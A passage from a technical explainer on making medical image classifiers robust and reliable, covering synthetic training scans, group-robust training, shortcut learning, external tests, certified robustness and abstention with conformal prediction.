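
The combined method was rarely the best at handling changed contrast, but it resisted attacks, which augmentation alone did not do well. The evidence about ordinary variation is narrow, because the researchers used the same types of contrast change in training and testing. The ultrasound frames came from only 195 videos, and the researchers do not say whether frames from one video could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

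### Training on random synthetic scans

*Domain randomization* avoids the need to guess a particular scanner's settings. Developers generate training images with such varied properties that a real scan should fall within their range. In *SynthSeg*, Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021) used only generated images to train a network that outlines structures in brain scans.

They began with 1,020 *label maps*, 3D outlines of real brains that record which structure occupies each point. For every training step, the software makes a new scan:

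1. It picks a label map and randomly rotates, stretches and warps it.
2. For each structure k, it draws a mean brightness μ_k between 0 and 255 and a spread σ_k between 0 and 35. It then draws the brightness of each point in that structure from a Gaussian distribution with those values.
3. It adds uneven brightness across the scan, and changes the overall contrast.
4. It blurs the scan and removes slices to imitate a lower resolution, then enlarges the result to the original grid.

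White matter might be brighter than grey matter in one scan and darker in the next, so the network can't depend on either pattern and must use shape and position. The warped label map is the correct answer for the synthetic scan and matches it exactly.

The table compares the Dice scores of SynthSeg and a network trained on real T1 scans, a common type of brain MRI. The "adaptive" column gives the best result from three methods that adjust to each new kind of scan, either by further training or by fitting a statistical model to each scan.

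| Test scans | Trained on real T1 | Best adaptive method | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, familiar source | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| T1, another source | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| T2 MRI | – | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| FLAIR MRI, 5 mm slices | – | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CT, 3 mm slices | – | 0.71 | 0.76 |

SynthSeg scored 0.03 lower on familiar scans and higher on all the others. Software drew many of the reference outlines, so small differences between high scores mean little, and Billot and colleagues treat all scores above 0.85 on those scans as equally good. The CT result comes from only six patients.

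The network performed worse when it was trained on more realistic synthetic scans. When the researchers matched the scans' contrast and resolution to each target dataset and retrained the network each time, the average Dice score fell by 0.026. They explain this partly by saying that a simulation of a particular scanner contains mistaken assumptions, and that training with random settings makes the network less dependent on them.

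Random warping did not supply enough variety in anatomy. For the 30 test patients with the most enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), the Dice score was 0.047 higher when the training maps included 1,000 outlines from young, ageing and diseased people instead of only 20 hand-drawn ones. Billot and colleagues left tumours to future work. Applying the method to pneumonia would be difficult because developers would need to simulate the disease convincingly, including the faint signs that radiologists disagree about.

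### Training for the worst-served group

Augmentation and domain randomization still minimise an average loss, which can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose 900 training scans come from scanner A and 100 from scanner B, and a developer can choose between two classifiers:

| Classifier | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Second | 6% | 40% | 9.4% |

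The second classifier has a lower average error than the first but twice the error for patients on scanner B. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found a similar trade-off in practice in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender. A stronger penalty on large network weights raised average test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered accuracy on the worst group from 41.1% to 37.8%.

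*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst group instead:

min_θ max_g E_{(x,y)∼P_g} [ℓ(θ; (x, y))]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, P_g is the distribution of images x and labels y in group g, and ℓ is the loss. With error rate as the loss, this objective favours the first classifier, whose highest group error rate is 20%, compared with 40% for the second. It also protects against changes in the mix of groups. If scanner B produced 90% of the scans, the first classifier's average error would be 19% and the second's 36.6%.

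The training software keeps a weight q_g for each group. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. With two groups weighted 0.5 each and η = 0.1, a loss of 2 on an example from one group raises that group's weight to about 0.55. Groups with high losses therefore have increasing influence on training.

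This method can fail when a large network memorises the training set, because the loss is then almost zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. On the celebrity photographs, group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% worst-group accuracy with standard settings. With the stronger penalty, which prevented memorisation, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Average accuracy under that penalty was 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for ordinary training.

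Developers must record which group each training image belongs to, though the deployed network doesn't need this information. The objective covers any mixture of the recorded groups, but not a scanner or population missing from them.

### Shortcuts

A network takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a cue that happens to accompany the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital was such a cue in their pneumonia data. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUROC of 86.1% on the combined test set.

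A neural network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would not hide the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

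To test whether pneumonia classifiers exploit this, the researchers assembled training sets with equal numbers of patients from both hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both had a rate of 5%, the classifier's AUROC was 73.9% on new scans from those hospitals and 73.2% on scans from a third hospital system in Indiana. When Mount Sinai's rate was 9.9% and the NIH's was 0.1%, the AUROC rose to 89.9% on new scans from the two hospitals but fell to 64.1% in Indiana, so a developer who tested only on scans from the original hospitals would have chosen the classifier that did worse elsewhere.

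Using data from one hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. One manufacturer's images had inverted colours, with air shown as white, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images themselves.

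Augmentation may leave a shortcut intact, since a slightly blurred metal token still identifies the hospital. An input check is also unlikely to help, because the scans resemble the training data. Group DRO can discourage a shortcut, but only if developers know about it and define a group for each combination of cue and label. For pneumonia, the groups would be sick and healthy patients at each hospital. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on photographs in which waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 21.3% for ordinary training and 84.6% for group DRO.

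### What a test at another hospital shows

An *external test* uses data from a hospital that supplied no training data. It can expose shortcuts that work only at the original site. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that classifiers lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from another source. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) also reports high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones, and attributes the gap to cues such as the X-ray machine and the patient's position. External tests used to be rare. According to a review cited by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, fewer than 6% of 516 studies of AI for medical images included one.

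A good result at one external site doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier, trained at Mount Sinai, had an AUROC of 80.2% on new scans from there and 71.7% at the NIH, a statistically significant drop. The drop to 75.6% in Indiana was not significant, but the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval ran from 67.4% to 83.8%, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

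The threshold may not carry over to a new hospital either. Zech and colleagues reset it at each site when calculating the measures that depend on it, so that the classifier caught 95% of pneumonia cases. The hospital would need its own labelled scans to do this. If it kept the old threshold, it might miss many more cases or flag far more patients without pneumonia, even if the AUROC stayed the same.

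When a model performs worse on data from another hospital, the cause could be the labels, the patients, the scanner or a shortcut the model learned. Mount Sinai's patients, for example, were older than those at the other sites, and its labels used a looser standard, counting pneumonia as present when the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility. To help narrow down the cause, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* used altered versions of an external test set from Leeds, including one that counted other kinds of pneumonia as positive along with COVID-19. If a classifier does just as well on that version, it may be detecting pneumonia in general.

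Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Because doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube, and a classifier may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could pass external tests wherever doctors use the same treatment, then miss patients in the emergency department who haven't been treated yet. To catch this error, the external test would need to include enough X-rays taken before treatment and report results for those patients separately.

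## Certificates: proofs that a small change cannot alter the answer

Unlike a robust accuracy figure, a certificate covers every attack within the perturbation budget, including those nobody has invented yet. Developers can get one by combining a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image, or by calculating limits on the network's output.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* turns any classifier into a new, smoothed classifier whose answers can carry certificates. For one scan, it works as follows:

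1. Make many copies of the scan and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
2. Run the classifier on each copy. The most common label, A, is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower limit on p_A, the probability that a noisy copy gets label A, and an upper limit on p_B, the probability of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function Φ.

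No change δ whose length √(Σδ_i²) is less than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the two limits are 0.9 and 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The method works because noisy copies of a scan and noisy copies of a slightly altered scan overlap heavily, so the classifier must give label A to a similar share of both. For any classifier, a change of length r lowers p_A at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.1 can lower it from 90% to 81%, and a change of length 0.32 can lower it to 50%, where another label could be equally common.

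The radius is small for images. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 greyscale image, a change of length 0.32 alters each pixel by 0.32/224 = 0.0014, or about a third of one grey level in 255. The same radius covers larger changes to fewer pixels, such as 8 levels on each of 100 pixels or 81 levels on a single one. R would have to be about 7 to cover a change of 8 levels on every pixel, a common limit in tests of adversarial training.

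More noise gives a larger R for the same p_A, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, so p_A falls. Developers can reduce this problem by training the classifier on noisy images or by using a second network to remove the noise before classification.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the certificate depends on sampling. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives the usual practice as 100,000 runs per image, with a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. If 900 of 1,000 copies get label A, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.87 and R is 0.28. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, R is 0.32. Too few runs also cap the radius. With 100 runs, R can't exceed 0.38, because the lower limit is only 0.93 even if every copy gets the same label.

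A smoothing certificate is therefore a proof with a small chance of error, and it applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network. Smoothed classifiers tend to withstand larger changes than their certificates cover. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap partly to overcautious statistics and partly to the certificate formula, which ignores how smoothly the underlying network behaves.

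### Calculating limits on the output

*Interval bound propagation* starts with the range of values each pixel could take and works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. If the final range lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold, the label cannot change. Take a network with two pixels and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7

It diagnoses pneumonia when z is positive. If both pixels are 0.5, then h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and z = 0.3.

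With a budget of 0.05 per pixel, h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.1. Therefore z is at least 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.1, which proves that the diagnosis is stable.

With a budget of 0.1, h₁ can be as low as 0.8 and h₂ as high as 0.2, so the calculation gives a lower limit of −0.1, which does not prove that the answer stays the same. But h₁ is lowest when x₁ and x₂ are both 0.4, and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, so the two extremes cannot occur in the same image.

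*Branch and bound* solves this by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and z is at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. If x₁ > x₂, then z = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.7 = 2x₂ − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1, so the diagnosis is stable in both cases. With a budget of 0.2, no proof exists because the image (0.3, 0.3) gives z = −0.1.

Each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵. Verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, need tighter limits on neuron values to rule out most cases early. The verifier α,β-CROWN came first in the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It sets each neuron's limits with linear functions instead of fixed ranges, which keeps track of neurons that depend on the same pixels.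 It then splits the cases that remain undecided.

The competition's networks for CIFAR-100 and a similar set of photographs have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, and verifiers get 100 seconds per image. The largest network has 138 million weights, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which alter a single pixel. The type of network also affects how hard it is to verify. The designers cut the two vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, to fewer than 80,000 weights to make verification easier. These transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the allowed change is just one grey level. Verifiers attempt networks of all these sizes, but may run out of time before reaching a verdict.

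Verifiers can also be wrong. Many assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the threshold can depend on the software that runs the network. Verifiers may also contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and one set of problems contains hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that "prove" false claims.

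Developers can avoid the search by building a network whose output cannot change quickly. If z changes by at most L times the length of the alteration, where L is the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the label stays the same for any alteration shorter than |z|/L. With L = 1 and z = 0.3, the radius is 0.3, and calculating it takes one run of the network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks built this way with 1 to 2 billion weights. The National Academies report's objection that proofs do not scale to large networks therefore applies mainly to networks that developers did not design for certification.

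### Certified outlines of organs

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) applied smoothing to each pixel of an outline. The method added noise to an image 100 times, each time removing most of it with a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs and running an ordinary segmentation network on the result. It certified a pixel's label only if the statistics showed that at least 75% of noisy copies would agree on it, which gives a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ. Otherwise it withheld the label. It also corrected for multiple tests, because each pixel is a separate chance of a false certificate.

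The table shows Dice scores for their best network on a set of 247 chest X-rays, which they split between training, validation and testing. The first row gives the scores for the ordinary network, without noise or certificates.

| Noise σ | Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Pixels withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
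| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

The lungs and heart are large enough that the network could still find them after adding and removing noise had erased fine detail, but the score for the thin clavicles fell sharply. A small tumour would probably be affected more like a clavicle than a lung. The scores also exclude withheld pixels, many of which lay around the clavicles, so they overstate the quality of the complete outline.

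At a radius of 0.67, an earlier method without the denoising step scored only 0.07 on the lungs. The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers trained the earlier method's network on noise of 0.25 but tested it on noise of 1.00. At noise of 0.25, the earlier method did slightly better. Even the largest radius is modest. Spread evenly over a 512 by 512 image, it again comes to about a third of a grey level per pixel.

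### Certifying confidence with CalCErt

Even when a label is certified, an attacker may be able to change the confidence attached to it. For example, raising the confidence of a "healthy" diagnosis from 60% to 99% could mean that nobody checks the scan. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) tried to limit how misleading the confidence can become.

They sort predictions into bins by confidence. A bin's miscalibration is the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. For changes of length up to R, their upper limit on the miscalibration of bin k is

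measured gap + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L_k R

The second term allows for sampling error, where m is the number of images in the bin and α is 0.05. The third allows for the effect of the change, where L_k is the fastest rate at which confidence changes for any image in the bin. Suppose a bin has 200 images, an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 80%. If L_k is 0.5 and R is 0.1, the limit is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.20.

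This was tested on 11 medical image classification tasks with R = 0.1. On the eight tasks where the test data matched the calibration data, the limit held in roughly 90% to 99% of bins, compared with less than half for two simpler methods. On the other three, where the data differed, it held less often.

These limits are too loose to help much. For the two smaller vision transformers, the average gap between the limit and the measured miscalibration was 0.32 to 0.50 on the eight matched tasks. A hospital might know only that a reported confidence of 90% could be off by 40 points.

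CalCErt also falls short of the proof that "certifies" implies, because it estimates L_k from the gradient at each original image. The confidence may change faster at a nearby altered image, and a proof would have to rule that out. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is an approximation and call the work exploratory.

### A certified answer can be wrong, or already altered

A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report that a smoothed network on ImageNet had certified answers for 70.1% of images at a radius of 0.14, but answers that were both certified and correct for only 56.1%, so about one in five certified answers was wrong.

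*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certificates do not yet make a model secure. From a certificate's radius, a hospital learns only the distance from its scan to the nearest image with a different label. Researchers usually describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the original image is unaltered and its label correct. A researcher can check this with a labelled test set, but a hospital can't. Because an altered image can also have a certificate, the certificate doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the scan.

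Suppose a scan arrives with the label "healthy" and a certified radius of 0.32. If the hospital knew that no attacker could make a change longer than 0.2, the certificate would be useful, because the original scan would lie within 0.2 of the received one and the classifier would have given it the same label. But an attacker does not have to stay within that limit. A change of length 3 alters each pixel of a 224 by 224 image by only about 3 grey levels on average, which might be invisible. It could move a scan that shows pneumonia so far into the region the classifier labels healthy that the altered scan also gets a certificate.

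The choice of norm also leaves some minor changes outside the guarantee. Brightening every pixel by one grey level is a change of length 0.88, almost three times the certified radius. Rotating or shifting the image slightly can produce a much longer change, though a radiologist would hardly notice it. Cullen and colleagues say that certificates can also help attackers by revealing where no successful alteration exists, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

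Their broader worry is that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent, so that certification becomes "security theatre". They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that a false sense of security could lead users to neglect other defences. This argument relies on an analogy with research into how people understand privacy guarantees, so it is less well supported than the point about altered scans, which doesn't depend on how users behave.

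### Reducing the number of runs

At 10 milliseconds per run, 100,000 runs take nearly 17 minutes per scan on one processor. The runs are independent, so a hospital could split them across many processors, but it would still have to pay for the computation.

Voráček's method reduces the number of runs without weakening the guarantee. The usual procedure fixes that number in advance, even though ten runs may be enough to show that a scan won't be certified at the required radius. If the result is still unclear after 100,000 runs, the developer can't simply add more, because the first test has already used up the permitted 0.1% chance of error. Voráček spreads that chance over repeated checks, so the software can stop as soon as the result is clear and otherwise continue.

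ProxC, a method from Zargarbashi and colleagues, saves far more computation but gives a weaker guarantee. It adds noise to the image once and approves the network's answer if the network's confidence in it is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the method first runs the full smoothing procedure on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images. It then uses the lowest threshold at which the one-sample test seldom approves an answer that smoothing could not certify.

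ProxC guarantees that, on average, an attacker who stays within the radius can get a changed answer approved for at most 5% of inputs. The calibration target must be below 5% because the attacker can also try to influence the quick test. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%.

The table compares methods on ImageNet at that radius. The networks differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

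| Method | Guarantee applies to | Approved (%) | Approved and correct (%) | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Each image | 70.1 | 56.1 | 2,000 |
| ProxC | The average | 56.1 | 48.5 | 51 |
| ProxC, then smoothing if it rejects | The average | 72.4 | – | 829 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | Each image | – | 41.2 | 1 |

ProxC still needs 50 of its 51 runs to choose the label by majority vote. The combined method approves slightly more images than smoothing alone because it adds ProxC's approvals, some of which may be false.

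The saving is worth less at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, ProxC approved 29% of images and smoothing approved 55%. At 0.75, ProxC gave no usable results because no threshold could meet the calibration target, not even one that rejects every image. The target falls to about 0.08%, but the procedure always counts one extra error as a precaution, which is already 0.2% with 500 images. A variant that used much more computation during calibration did reach 0.75 with a different network.

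Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC only where occasional false approvals are tolerable, such as auditing a large dataset or deciding which inputs need the full procedure. The 5% limit is an average over all inputs, and they warn that the rate can be higher for rare classes, which in a hospital could include a rare disease. An attacker who can choose the patient could target those scans, whereas a smoothing certificate gives the same guarantee for every scan that receives one.

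## Withholding doubtful answers: abstention and conformal prediction

A certified answer can still be wrong, and even a well-trained classifier may have low confidence in its label for a faint haze on an ordinary chest scan. The system can then abstain and refer the scan to a radiologist, or return several possible labels instead of one. Both options need a threshold, which determines how many errors get through and how much work is left for people.

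### When abstaining costs less than answering

Let p be the probability that the classifier's label for a scan is right. If a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c, then answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is therefore cheaper whenever

1 − p > c

This is *Chow's rule*, which goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. It picks the option with the lower expected harm for every scan, so no other rule can do less harm on average. If a wrong answer does as much harm as 20 referrals, c is 0.05 and the system should answer only when p is at least 95%.

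Errors rarely all cost the same. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, give the general form of the rule, which replaces 1 − p with the *conditional risk*:

r(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) ℓ(y, h(x))

Here h(x) is the classifier's label for scan x, and ℓ is the cost of giving that label when the true one is y. Suppose missing a case of pneumonia costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and a referral costs 2. The system should answer "healthy" only if the probability of pneumonia is at most 2%, and "pneumonia" only if it is at least 80%. It should therefore refer a scan with a 10% probability of pneumonia, although "healthy" would be right nine times in ten.

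Hospitals may find these costs hard to quantify. They can instead set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. As Franc and colleagues explain, the best strategy is still to rank scans by conditional risk and answer those with the lowest. Both versions require correct probabilities and in-distribution inputs. A real classifier has only a confidence score, which may be a poor estimate of p.

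### The risk-coverage curve

To see how well a score works at every threshold, developers sort the test cases from most to least confident and calculate the selective risk after each one. Plotting this risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. With a useful score, the risk starts low and rises towards the classifier's overall error rate as coverage approaches 100%.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines it as the failure rate among the r highest-scoring decisions, averaged over every r from 1 to n. Lower is better, and either a more accurate classifier or a better ranking can reduce it.

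AURC heavily weights the most confident errors. If a classifier gets one of five scans wrong, AURC is 0.04 when the error is its least confident answer, 0.09 when it is the fourth most confident, 0.26 when it is the second and 0.46 when it is the first. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) propose dividing the errors among answered cases by the number of all cases, not just those answered. In the example, each step up the confidence ranking then adds 0.04. Confident errors may well deserve extra weight, because nobody is likely to check them, but in AURC the weight comes from dividing by a small number of cases rather than from any estimate of harm.

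Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the new measure substantially changed the scores' rankings on five of them.

### A threshold that bounds selective risk

A selective risk measured on a test set is only an estimate, and choosing the threshold that looks best on that set makes it optimistic. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe an algorithm that allows for both problems. The developer supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled calibration cases, a target risk and a permitted chance of failure δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

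1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence and try the middle one's score as the threshold.
2. Count the n cases that the system would answer and the e errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which answers more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the search range each time, for k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps.

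The limit b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ/k

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in n cases if the true error rate were b. Each of the k limits is too low with probability at most δ/k, so the probability that any is too low is at most δ.

In the earlier example, the pneumonia classifier answered 80 of 100 scans and made 4 errors. If these scans were the calibration set and δ were 5%, the measured risk of 5% would give a limit of about 14%. With 10,000 scans and the same percentages, the limit would be about 5.7%. A hospital that wants a tight guarantee therefore needs thousands of labelled scans.

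Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. The limit still holds if the confidence score predicts errors poorly, but there may be no threshold that meets the target.

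Medical results depend on the task. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) applied a similar procedure to photographs of skin conditions and to slides that may contain tumour tissue. Raising the threshold increased the guaranteed accuracy only until too few calibration cases remained to support a strong claim. On the slides, 10,000 calibration images supported higher guaranteed accuracies than 1,000 did.

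The limit holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the distribution changes, though not on medical data. In one of their 32 tasks, a classifier learned from art, photographs and sketches and then had to label cartoons. They set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images and applied them to the new kind. Accuracy was generally higher among the accepted images than overall, but in some domains the gain was too small to justify the number of images rejected. Classifiers trained to withstand such shifts did no better on the accepted images than ordinary ones.

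### Which confidence score to use

The maximum softmax probability takes the least computation of any score, because the classifier already produces it. *Temperature scaling* adjusts it by dividing the logits by a constant T, fitted on labelled data, before applying the softmax function. Confidence falls as T rises, and T = 1 leaves it unchanged. For the pneumonia classifier, a logit of z = 2 gives a probability of 88% without scaling, 92% with T = 0.8 and 73% with T = 2.

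With a single output z, temperature scaling can't change how the scans rank by confidence, so it leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Scaling can help with Chow's rule, which needs actual probabilities, but only if the temperature T is right for the patients being scanned.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether a T fitted on one hospital's images also works on another's. They trained two networks on CheXpert, fitted T on 202 CheXpert images, and applied it to more than 1,700 images from MIMIC-CXR for each of two conditions, collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. The average gap between confidence and accuracy barely changed. For one network detecting fluid, it was 18 percentage points both before and after scaling. Average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and condition, in one case from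 72% to 76%.

This last result, which Zhang and colleagues emphasise, follows directly from the fitted values of T. All were below 1, so they raised the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. The more informative finding is that an adjustment fitted at one hospital did almost nothing to correct the probabilities at another. The set of 202 images was also very small for fitting it.

*Monte Carlo dropout* runs the network many times, switching off random neurons each time, and uses the average or the spread of the answers. An *ensemble* trains several networks separately and does the same with their answers. Both take more computation than a single run, and the evidence that they rank errors better is mixed. Geifman and El-Yaniv found almost no difference between dropout and softmax on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, when the system answered 60% of images, the error rate was about 10% with softmax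 and above 20% with dropout.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the broadest comparison of methods for finding a classifier's wrong answers. They argue that researchers had split this problem into several fields that never tested their methods against each other. They compared methods from all these fields on ordinary test images, distorted images, images from new sources and images of unknown classes. No method consistently beat softmax confidence, either from a single run or averaged over 50 dropout runs. Out-of-distribution scores were the best only for images plainly unlike the training data.

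The table gives some of their results for detecting tumours in tissue slides, as AURC multiplied by 1,000. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict the probability of the correct label.

| Confidence score | Type of network | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Convolutional | 10.1 | 143 |
| Softmax with dropout | Convolutional | 6.9 | 151 |
| ConfidNet | Convolutional | 5.0 | 132 |
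| Softmax | Vision transformer | 0.09 | 62.5 |
| Softmax with dropout | Vision transformer | 0.05 | 304 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Vision transformer | 1.23 | 95.1 |

Every score was much worse at the new hospital, and the differences between hospitals were far larger than most differences between methods. ConfidNet did best among the convolutional results shown, but on wildlife photographs from new sources its AURC was 144, compared with 69.5 for softmax. Dropout helped the vision transformer slightly at familiar hospitals but was almost five times worse at the new one. Dropout also changes the predicted labels, so part of that gap may come from extra errors rather than worse ranking.

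Softmax hardly separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones in *OpenMIBOOD*. This is compatible with the result from Jaeger and colleagues, because they scored the methods on finding wrong answers rather than unfamiliar images. They also tested whether measures meant for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty each worked best where theory predicts, and found no clear distinction.

Computers often round very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the order among the most confident answers. An easy remedy is to calculate with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. In their tests, this raised the score's AUROC for spotting errors from 86% to 95% for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

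Jaeger and colleagues did not test ensembles, but Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) tested one in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, on the different task of finding wrongly labelled pixels in outlines of skin lesions. They used each score to flag 10% of every image and measured what share of the errors far from the outline it caught. A single network's uncertainty caught 21%, disagreement among five networks caught 27%, and a separate network trained to predict errors caught 53%. The ensemble helped a little, but all five networks often made the same confident mistakes.

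### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* builds sets of labels from any classifier's scores and guarantees their average set coverage. With 999 calibration cases and a permitted error level α of 10%, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, calculate a score that is high when the true label looks implausible, such as 1 minus the classifier's probability for that label.
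2. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position ⌈(999 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 900 as the threshold q.
4. For a new image, calculate the score of every possible label and return all labels that score at most q.

If q is 0.85, a label needs a probability of at least 15% to enter the set. When the classifier gives a scan 70% for pneumonia, 20% for healthy and 10% for a collapsed lung, the set contains pneumonia and healthy.

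The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new case's true label together with the 999 calibration scores. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The set contains the true label if the new score is among the 900 smallest, which has a probability of at least 900/1,000 = 90%. The argument doesn't require the classifier to be good or its probabilities to be correct, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

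The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. For any one calibration set of 999 cases, the true coverage of the prediction sets will usually lie between about 88% and 92%.

### What an average of 90% can hide

Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 93.3% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 60% of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 93.3% + 0.1 × 60% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though the sets miss the true label for two in five patients in the smaller group.

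Mehrtens and colleagues found a similar pattern with seven skin conditions. Overall set coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Moles are common and apparently easier to recognise, so their higher coverage offset the shortfall for the other conditions.

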